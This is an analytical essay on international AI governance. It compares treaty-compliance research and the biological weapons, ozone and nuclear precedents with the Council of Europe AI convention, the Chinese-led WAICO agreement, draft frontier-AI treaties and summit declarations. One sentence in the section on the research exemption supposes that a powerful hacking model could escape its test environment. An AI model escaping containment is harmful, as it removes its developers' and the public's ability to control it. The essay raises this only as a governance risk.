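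The review team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty), so that it could combine outcomes as different as trade and child health. Suppose one treaty cuts pollution by 2% with a standard error of 1, and another cuts it by 20% with a standard error of 10. Both results have a Z-statistic of 2, although the second effect is ten times as large. The pooled scores are therefore a better measure of how clearly researchers could detect an effect than of how large it was. A field with few studies or noisy data may show no significant effect even if some of its treaties work well.

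Comparing members with non-members is also difficult when nearly every state has joined, as with the Convention on the Rights of the Child. If a treaty also changes what non-members do, the comparison will miss that part of its effect. So the review is good evidence that treaties often disappoint, but much weaker evidence that any particular treaty failed.

### High compliance with easy treaties

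The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took a more optimistic view of treaties, arguing in the early 1990s that states generally keep their agreements. They treated this as a working assumption because they thought nobody could measure the overall rate of compliance. When a state falls short, they argued, the cause is usually something other than a calculated decision to cheat, such as ambiguous wording in the treaty, a lack of money or staff to carry it out, or social and economic changes beyond the government's control. They favoured technical and financial help, better ways of settling disputes, and more transparency. They considered sanctions costly and hard to use fairly, since only powerful states can impose them alone.

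Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but disputed the explanation. States can choose treaties that they would find easy to keep, so compliance alone does not measure the depth of cooperation. They give the example of an imaginary school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. Its orchestras make no more mistakes at concerts than those in a district that kept its rehearsals, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

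They illustrate the link between depth and enforcement with an example of two states that would each set tariffs of 100% without an agreement. If a treaty cuts tariffs by 5%, each state can deter the other from cheating by threatening to suspend cooperation for two periods. As the cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Under their assumptions, even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. A shallow treaty can therefore succeed with little enforcement, but its success is not evidence that a deeper treaty could succeed with equally little.

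Both explanations probably apply to AI, though to different states. A small country that agreed to test every model on its market might fail because it could not hire enough testers, and many governments could honestly disagree about which models a rule covers. Assistance and clearer drafting would help in these cases. The United States and China have far more capacity, so if either let a favoured company skip a required test, the violation would more likely be deliberate.

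Hoffman's results on enforcement and transparency also tend to support Downs and colleagues. They do not settle the dispute, because negotiators may add oversight to the treaties where they expect cheating, which would make oversight look less useful than it is.

### Constraining states or screening them

Even a deep treaty with good compliance may not have changed anyone's behaviour, because the states that join may differ from those that don't (the selection problem).

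Suppose 100 states are considering a treaty that requires developers to test AI models before release. Fifty are cautious, and 90% of them would require testing even without the treaty. The other fifty are reluctant, and only 20% of them would. Forty cautious states and 10 reluctant ones sign the treaty, but it doesn't change whether any state requires testing.

| | Signatories that require testing | Non-signatories that require testing |
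|---|---|---|
| Cautious states | 36 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
| Reluctant states | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| All states | 38 of 50 (76%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

The treaty's true effect is zero, but an observer who compared the two groups would find a gap of 42 percentage points and might attribute all of it to the treaty.

Now suppose signing does change the reluctant states, so that 6 of the 10 that signed require testing instead of 2. The rate among all signatories rises to 84% and the gap to 50 points. But the treaty has raised its signatories' rate by only 8 points, and the other 42 points of the gap still come from selection.

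Political scientists have debated a real case of this in the rules of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A member that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. In 2000 Beth Simmons estimated that this commitment made states up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict these payments, after controlling for economic conditions.

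von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26%, and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76%. However, much of the change came before signing. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the last four years before they did so. This fits how the IMF works. Its staff usually urge a country to remove its restrictions first, and to accept the legal duty only afterwards.

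von Stein then modelled the decision to sign together with later behaviour, to allow for influences on both that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. In the first year after a state lifted its restrictions, the treaty made it about 13 points less likely to bring them back. By the second year, the effect had almost vanished. She concluded that Article VIII mainly works as a screen: the effort needed to qualify keeps out governments that would not comply.

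In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied to von Stein that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government that expects to keep its promise is more likely to sign, but once it has signed, it also risks its reputation if it breaks the promise when keeping it becomes inconvenient. They added that states may change their policies before joining because they intend to join, in which case von Stein's method leaves out part of the treaty's effect.

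They also made a serious statistical criticism. Von Stein's model included a variable that equals one only in years after a country has signed. This variable predicts having signed almost perfectly, which prevents this type of model from producing reliable estimates. When they reran her model without the correction for unmeasured selection, the estimated effect for the first year after a state lifted its restrictions rose only from about 13 to 16 points. Most of the gap between her results and Simmons's therefore came from other choices, especially how to account for the time since a state's last restriction.

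Simmons and Hopkins instead matched new signatories with non-signatories that had the same recent record of restrictions and were similar in income, trade and other respects. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 4 to 43 points. Simmons and Hopkins found good matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories they studied, and matching cannot rule out hidden differences in political will.

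The size of the effect remains in dispute, but neither side thinks that states join at random. A later study by the political scientist T. Camber Warren and co-authors found that a shift in the ruling party's politics affects whether a country keeps its Article VIII commitments. Observers may therefore learn more from a signature about the government that signed than about its successor.

A treaty that only screens its members, without changing what they do, can still help predict their behaviour. If the IMF has checked that a country has lifted its restrictions, the country's membership is informative even if the legal duty has no further effect. A state can sign a declaration on AI without passing any comparable check, so the signing process screens out very few states.

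### Biological weapons: many members and no inspectors

Three older treaties, each with nearly every state as a member, show how little the total can reveal.

| Treaty | Who has joined | How members can detect cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | More than 185 states | No standing inspectorate |
| Montreal Protocol | 198 parties, including every UN member state | National reports, trade records and measurements of the air |
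| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 191 states, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 | International inspectors |

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official treaty records. Around the same time, it set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes that went on to employ tens of thousands of people and develop weapons from anthrax, smallpox and plague. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the weapons programme only in 1992.

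The Soviet Union was a founding member of the Biological Weapons Convention, but its ratification was no evidence of restraint. It could benefit from other states' promises while running what was probably the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention may still have influenced other governments, and few states are known to have such programmes today. But many may never have wanted them, so the selection problem applies here too.

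Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to add inspections. Negotiations collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. Coe and Vaynman identified the same tradeoff between transparency and security in arms control generally. The tradeoff is especially hard in biology because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon.

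*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) argues that the convention and a UN Security Council resolution already provide a legal basis for making companies that sell custom-made DNA screen their orders, and that states need only clarify that their duties include screening. But according to the paper, consensus on new or expanded obligations will probably be hard to reach in the present political climate.

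### The ozone layer: making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that a broad treaty can be strong. States adopted it in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. It has since ended about 98% of the use of these substances. Hoffman's review found no significant effect for environmental treaties as a group, but a group average can hide individual successes like this one.

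The protocol changed the incentives to join. Members had to stop trading with non-members in the controlled chemicals and, later, in certain products that contained them. A country outside the treaty therefore risked losing suppliers and customers. Poorer countries received extra time to comply and, from the early 1990s, money from a fund that richer members financed.

Barrett's model of ten states shows why trade measures can matter so much. In the example where a state's restraint lowers its own payoff by 2.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1, a fourth state stayed out because it got 3 outside the treaty and only 1.5 inside. If a trade ban lowers each outsider's payoff by 2, staying out is worth only 1, so the fourth state joins. The same calculation applies to each remaining state, up to the tenth. The ban makes joining better by 0.5 however many states are already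 members, whereas without it a larger membership made staying outside more attractive.

It also helped that few companies made CFCs and that some of the largest expected to sell the substitutes. The agreement may have worked partly because complying became cheaper, which makes the treaty's own effect hard to isolate.

The Montreal Protocol's record on violations gives some support to both sides of the compliance debate. In the mid-1990s Russia admitted that it could not meet its deadlines for ending production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Other members restricted its exports of the chemicals but also paid for help in closing its factories, and production ended in 2000. Russia's violation was mostly a failure of capacity, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but fixing it took pressure as well as assistance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and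 they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could do this by sampling the air, without entering any factories. The emissions then fell sharply.

### Nuclear weapons: inspections and absentees

The NPT, which entered into force in 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

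Four states have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan. The first three have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not officially admit it. For this treaty, the list of non-members is far more informative than the membership rate, which would have reached about 98% even with these three states absent.

Some members cheated as well. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the IAEA already visited. They had been checking the material Iraq declared and had little power to look for anything else. In response, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but only in countries that accept it. Libya gave up a secret programme in 2003. North Korea withdrew from the treaty that year and tested its first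 bomb in 2006. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in 2005 and again in June 2025.

The record is better than these cases alone suggest. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that in the treaty's first fifty years no country produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards, and only North Korea left. Inspections may have forced countries that wanted to cheat to move slowly, hide their work or leave openly.

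Measuring the treaty's effect is as difficult as in the IMF case. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes two kinds of member state. Some never wanted the bomb and gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted it but joined under pressure and were then stuck in the treaty. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart, because the second kind has every reason to look like the first. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

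The most careful study that CSIS describes, published in 2016 by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, estimated how likely each state was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with otherwise similar non-members. Non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members. If those chances stayed the same each year, about 50% of non-members and 11% of members would pursue nuclear weapons within a decade. A hidden difference between the groups would have to be quite large to reverse this result, though the study could miss a difference in nuclear ambitions because governments would hide them. The treaty therefore probably restrained some states, but the study does not prove how many.

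### How far the precedents apply to AI

Recent proposals for AI draw most on the nuclear case. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that states control advanced AI chips much as they control the material for nuclear weapons. The September 2026 call for an international institution that could enable verification suggests a role a little like the IAEA's. The analogy is strongest for chips, which are physical and hard to make, like enriched uranium. Only a few companies can produce the best ones.

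The analogy is weaker for the models themselves. A thief can copy an AI model without removing anything, which is impossible with uranium. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also changes very little, and the IAEA has long used 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as a rough benchmark. But if the compute needed to build an AI with some dangerous ability halved each year, a model that needs 100 units today would need only 12.5 in three years. Developers could then build it without coming near the limit of a treaty that covers training runs above 100 units. An AI treaty would have to keep revising its limits, or restrict something other than the size of training runs.

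AI is closer to biology than to nuclear power in how it mixes peaceful and military uses, and inspections would face the secrecy problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when states respond to that problem by omitting inspections. AI could avoid the same outcome, because frontier training needs large concentrations of chips, which may give outsiders more to detect than a small laboratory working with dangerous microbes.

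Private ownership is not a major difference between AI and CFCs, since private companies also made most CFCs and governments regulated them successfully at home. The availability of substitutes is a more important difference. A chemical company could replace a banned product with one that cooled a refrigerator about as well, but an AI developer told to delay its most capable model has no equally profitable substitute to sell. Its government may also want the model for military use, an interest governments did not have in aerosol cans.

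The ozone treaty's trade measures could still be worth copying. States that control the chip supply could sell freely to members of an AI agreement and refuse everyone else. Existing export controls do not by themselves encourage states to join, because they do not make access depend on membership. The threat of refusal would work much better on countries that depend on imported chips than on the United States, which designs the best ones, or China, which is building its own supply.

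The Montreal Protocol also lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. These "adjustments" bind every party without a new round of ratification, and members used them repeatedly as substitutes improved and the science became more alarming. A similar rule could help an AI treaty keep up with the technology by letting members change compute thresholds or required tests within months. But states might be slower to join, because they would be agreeing to limits they had not yet seen.

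## Binding AI agreements: signatures, ratifications and proposals

By December 2026, states could join two general agreements on AI that are binding under international law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, wrote one. China initiated the other, which sets up an organisation in Shanghai. Together they have 59 signatures, but the Council of Europe's convention sets no limit on how developers train or release frontier models, and no such limit appears in official accounts of the Shanghai agreement. Treaties that would set such limits exist only as researchers' drafts.

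| | Council of Europe convention | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 5 September 2024 | 16 July 2026 |
| Signatories | 21 (October 2026) | 38 (November 2026) |
| Went beyond signature | European Union | China, Russia |
| United States | Signed | Not a member |
| China | Not a signatory | Ratified |

### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The first agreement is a framework convention that the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers an AI system's whole life, from design to decommissioning, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). It takes a risk-based approach, so parties must do more where harm would be more serious or more likely.

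If a public agency used AI to decide who receives a disability benefit, a party to the convention would have to make sure rejected applicants could get enough information to challenge the decision and had somewhere to complain. It would also have to assess the system's risks and, "where appropriate", require testing before first use, but the convention does not specify the tests. Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence* says signatories can choose between legislative, administrative and other measures, so one might pass a statute while another publishes guidance.

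These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may change that choice at any time. This clause was a compromise, as the United States had reportedly wanted the convention to cover only public bodies unless a state chose to add companies. The choice matters for frontier AI because private organisations built 91% of the notable models of 2025.

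The convention also exempts three kinds of activity. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence is outside its scope. Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

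The research exemption covers much of what worries people about frontier AI. Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at breaking into computers and uses it only in its own experiments for six months. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could escape its test environment. The convention would probably not apply until the company released the model or ran tests that put other people at risk.

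Even after a model is released, the convention gives governments no compute limit, list of dangerous capabilities or incident-reporting deadline to enforce. A government could argue that a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon threatens the right to life, and regulate it under the convention's general duty to reduce risks. The convention permits that reading but does not require any particular safeguard.

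Supervision is light. Parties report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and can leave on about three months' notice. The convention has no international inspectors or penalties, so it lacks the kind of enforcement that Hoffman's review linked to better results.

### One ratification in two years

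The Council of Europe's AI convention had ten signatories on the first day, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. Eunews quotes Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General of the Council of Europe, as hoping that ratifications would follow quickly. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories and one ratification in late October 2026. The European Union had ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. By comparison, the High Seas Treaty gained 60 ratifications in its first two years.

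The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. After the fifth ratification, three months must pass, and the convention becomes binding on the first day of the following month. It had only one ratification as of late October, so it cannot enter into force before 2027. Some websites wrongly describe it as already in force.

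Very small states could bring the treaty into force. Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino, all Council of Europe members, have signed it. If they and Iceland ratified, the threshold would be met, though the four together have only about half a million people and no frontier developer. The oceans treaty's entry-into-force rule has the same weakness.

The 21 signatories are 15 Council of Europe members, five other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. None of the EU's 27 member states is listed separately, but the EU has declared that, within its own powers, the convention will apply wherever the EU treaties do. The 21 signatories therefore cover 47 countries, so the usual count understates participation.

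China was not eligible to sign the convention, so its absence should not be read as a refusal. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the eleven other states that helped to draft the convention could sign it. Any other state has to wait until the convention is in force and then be invited to join.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister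 Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more states that joined two weeks later: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November, China's Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members.

The agreement mostly establishes an institution, setting out the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership, according to CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report from Chinese state television. The organisation's first priority is to help developing countries use AI through training, joint research and policy exchanges. Its second is to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, partly through open-source projects. Its third is to support the United Nations in building a fair system of global governance. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization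 Established* (2026), a summary by the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards as a function.

The Foreign Ministry's account says the agreement aims to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". But none of these official accounts mentions a duty on members to test a model, limit its training or report an incident. CCTV News adds that joining will not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development, which makes a substantial safety obligation unlikely. The work on technical standards could still become relevant to frontier AI if members chose to write common safety tests.

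China was the first to ratify the agreement. In *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, a Foreign Ministry spokesman presented this as proof of China's commitment and said the organisation was still being prepared. Russia followed within two weeks. *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026) reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the Foreign Ministry to notify China. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification, and governments often use it when they do not need a vote in parliament. The announcements do not give the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to enter into force.

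### Draft treaties that would limit frontier AI

A shallow agreement can lead to a deeper one. In 1985, states adopted a convention in Vienna that provided for research and the exchange of information but did not require cuts in the production of any chemical. Two years later, the same process produced binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Not every agreement deepens in this way, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention have never managed to add inspections. Either of the two AI agreements could in principle be a first step, and several groups of researchers have described what a second might look like.

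The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would take effect with the agreement, without waiting for a model to fail a test. Its limit is a tenth of the level above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at around twenty times MIRI's limit.

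The draft would also require owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to register it and keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the ban, so a cluster small enough to be exempt from registration could not break the main rule in any useful time.

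A developer could use hidden chips to evade the limit. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 was equivalent to 1.6 million H100s. If one in a thousand of these stayed off the register, a developer who gathered them in one place could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days. Scher and colleagues rely on overlapping checks, including chip tracking, inspections, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers. Their low limit also leaves some margin, because a model trained just above it would be far weaker than today's best, and a cheat would need many more chips or much more time to build something dangerous.

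That margin shrinks as training methods improve. The draft therefore also bans research that would move AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, and lets a technical body revise the thresholds. Critics can fairly object that a research ban is much more intrusive than a chip register, because a new training method may begin as a few pages of mathematics. Governments would have to decide which ideas are dangerous and watch the people who work on them. The best reply is that only a limited number of people can do this research at the frontier, and most of them need large computers to test their ideas. This reply is weaker if AI systems can do more of the research, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI could make their proposal less effective.

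Enforcement is the most contentious part. A member could take "protective actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence, whether or not their state had joined. The member would normally have to try trade restrictions, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, it could sabotage a project, seize its chips or destroy a data centre by military force.

A treaty cannot normally bind states that have not consented to it, and the UN Charter prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The draft therefore could not make an attack on a non-member lawful simply by providing for it. Such an attack could also start the war the draft is meant to prevent. Supporters can reply that a government which believed a rival was about to build superintelligence might attack anyway, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect. If so, a treaty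 that states in advance what will provoke an attack, and requires milder measures first, may make one less likely. That depends on all sides interpreting the evidence in the same way, which is hard to count on in a crisis.

Many opponents object most to losing the benefits of advanced AI during a halt. If advanced AI brought one unit of benefit a year and a catastrophe did 500 units of harm, a ten-year halt would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. Supporters of the MIRI draft think the reduction would be far larger, while many opponents think it would be close to zero. This disagreement is mainly about how dangerous the technology is, so better drafting cannot settle it.

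After reviewing earlier proposals, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten recommended a milder, "conditional" treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). It would allow training above a compute threshold, but auditors would examine the model and the company's information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

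States could accept this treaty more easily, because they would give up nothing unless a model failed an audit. But it would work only if auditors could recognise a dangerous model in time, and if an institute were willing to stop a leading company from its own country. The MIRI draft avoids both problems by banning large training runs, but it would also stop many that would have been harmless.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, focuses more on getting states to join. An international body would certify countries, rather than individual companies, as meeting common standards of oversight. Members would refuse to import goods whose production relied on AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell chips to those countries. These restrictions resemble the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol.

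The import ban looks harder to enforce now than it did in 2023. So many companies use AI in design, accounting or customer service that customs officers could hardly tell which goods were produced with its help. Members would also find it expensive to shut out the United States or China, the countries the scheme most needs to influence. The restriction on chips is more practical, since so few companies make them.

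All three proposals would require more of the leading AI states than either existing agreement does. They come from researchers, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for theirs does not yet exist.

### What signatures, ratifications and declarations reveal

The United States signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024 under President Joe Biden, two months before Donald Trump was elected to succeed him. The register still lists it as a signatory. However, TNW reported that American officials argued at a UN meeting in July 2026 that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. Although the signature is good evidence of what the Biden administration was willing to endorse, it is poor evidence of what the Trump administration will do. This fits the finding that a change in the ruling party's politics affects whether a country keeps its commitments to the IMF.

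A signature on the WAICO agreement is even weaker evidence of restraint. If membership places no meaningful constraint on AI development, a government that plans to race has no reason to stay out, so cautious and reckless states are about equally likely to join. Signing is better evidence that a government wants access to Chinese technology and training, or a good relationship with Beijing. Georgia has signed both agreements, so the total of 59 counts it twice. Signing both was easy because, according to CCTV News, WAICO leaves its members free to cooperate with others.

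Ratification is a firmer commitment, but the first ratifications have come from parties that had little to change. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, three months before it signed the convention. When it signed, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen celebrated with the words "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", Eunews reported. The EU believed its own law already satisfied the text it was ratifying. As in the IMF case, the policy preceded the legal duty. The EU will probably comply with the convention, but ratification will probably have caused little of that compliance.

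The convention may have some effect later. If a future EU government wanted to repeal much of the AI Act, it would have to meet the convention's requirements in other ways or withdraw. But the convention is so flexible that a much weaker law might be enough.

China ratified the WAICO agreement less than four months after signing it, whereas the Council of Europe convention took 20 months to receive its first ratification. China had good reason to move quickly, because it designed the organisation, will host it and has promised that members will face no unnecessary limits, so the speed is not a sign of greater commitment to safety. Ratification of the MIRI draft by the United States or China would be much stronger evidence of that commitment, because the ratifying country would have to stop training runs its own companies were planning.

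The declarations attached to the Council of Europe convention reveal differences that the totals hide. Three of the 21 signatories have made one about private companies:

- Norway promised to apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly.
- Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures" but did not name any.
- The EU said it would apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act, and that other EU laws might also contribute.

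Norway's declaration is the broadest of the three, but Norway has not ratified the convention, so it is not yet bound to do what it declared. The EU's is the most specific, because readers can check what the law it cites requires. It is also narrower than Norway's, because it refers to companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU, but does not mention companies that only train them.

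China ratified the WAICO agreement without a declaration of this kind. The legislature's decision is a single sentence approving the agreement, and it appears in full in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026).

The United States and Britain have not declared how they would treat private companies under the convention, and they do not have to until they ratify. If the United States ever ratifies, its declaration will matter more than the addition of one more country to the count, because it will show whether the convention's duties apply to the companies that build most of the world's frontier models.

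## Summit declarations and United Nations processes

Most diplomacy on frontier AI has produced political declarations rather than treaties. Governments have issued one at each of four global summits since 2023, and leaders signed two more in the autumn of 2026. The number of countries endorsing the summit declarations rose from 28 to 90, but the last two summit declarations contain no specific promise about frontier models. The autumn texts are more specific, but far fewer states have signed them, and the United States and China have not.

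### Four summits

| Summit | Text | Endorsers | United States | China | Promise on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | To study shared risks together |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | To propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |
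| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 countries | No | Yes | Nothing specific |
| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes | None |
| Geneva, 2027 (planned) | None yet | | | | |

At the first summit, hosted by Britain, the countries present agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, according to the UK government. Their main concerns were cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both signed the declaration, accepting the same description of the danger.

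At the first summit, the Bletchley Declaration committed its signatories to little beyond research and further meetings, but a smaller group went further the next day. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that ten countries and the EU agreed on a plan for government agencies to test new models before and after release. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted the plan. China was not part of this group.

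The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries and the EU, meeting in Seoul, set an "ambition" to work with companies and researchers on proposals for the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. They aimed to develop these proposals before the next summit, in France. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* found that the statement gave few specifics, though it listed factors governments might consider, such as a model's capabilities and safeguards. Sixteen companies separately promised to publish safety frameworks.

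Unusually, the Seoul statement had a deadline, so its results can be checked. The statement governments issued in Paris nine months later contained no thresholds, and they have agreed on none since. It is arguable whether anyone broke a promise, since an ambition to develop proposals is easy to satisfy. But a country's inclusion on the Seoul list was poor evidence that it would help set limits.

France gave its summit a broader agenda, including jobs, energy use and public-interest AI. China and India endorsed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused. In his speech there, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Governments can therefore refuse to sign a text because they think it demands too much or because they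 find it vague or incomplete.

### What 90 countries endorsed in New Delhi

The New Delhi declaration has more endorsers than any earlier summit text, and they include both the United States and China. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes it as a nonbinding agreement about inclusive, human-centred AI. The official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has sections on access to AI, economic growth, security, science, skills and energy. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times but does not mention "frontier", "risk" or "safety".

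The declaration's endorsers mostly "take note of" or "recognize" projects that others may join. The project most closely related to safety is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and advice. A government could endorse the declaration and then help its companies develop AI as fast as possible without contradicting it. Companies also made voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), but these are separate from the states' declaration.

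None of this makes the summit a failure on its own terms. It was the first in the series held in the Global South, where many countries worry more about being left out of AI than about what frontier laboratories might build. The long list of endorsers shows wide interest in sharing the benefits of AI rather than wide agreement to make frontier models safer, so a chart of endorsements per summit would misleadingly suggest steady progress on safety.

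Published counts of the endorsers differ, mainly because the list kept growing. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported the Indian IT minister's first figure of 86 countries and two international organisations, but its headline counted all 88 as countries. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. Global Government Forum counted 89 countries and the EU but left out the other organisation. The ministry's list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances rural projects. A copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade still omits Guatemala.

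The ministry's list is the one to use because it is official and the most complete. An observer who mixed these sources could record a rise from 86 to 92 in a few days, partly because of the late arrivals and partly because two organisations were counted.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, an initiative of Norway's prime minister and Finland's president. The call is much more specific than the New Delhi declaration. For example, the leaders want independent evaluators to have enough access to a model to assess its risks.

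The leaders' best-known request is for mandatory testing before release, but the version published by the President of the Republic of Finland asks companies to include this testing in their own safety protocols. Only a government can require an unwilling company to test, and the leaders do not promise to pass any laws.

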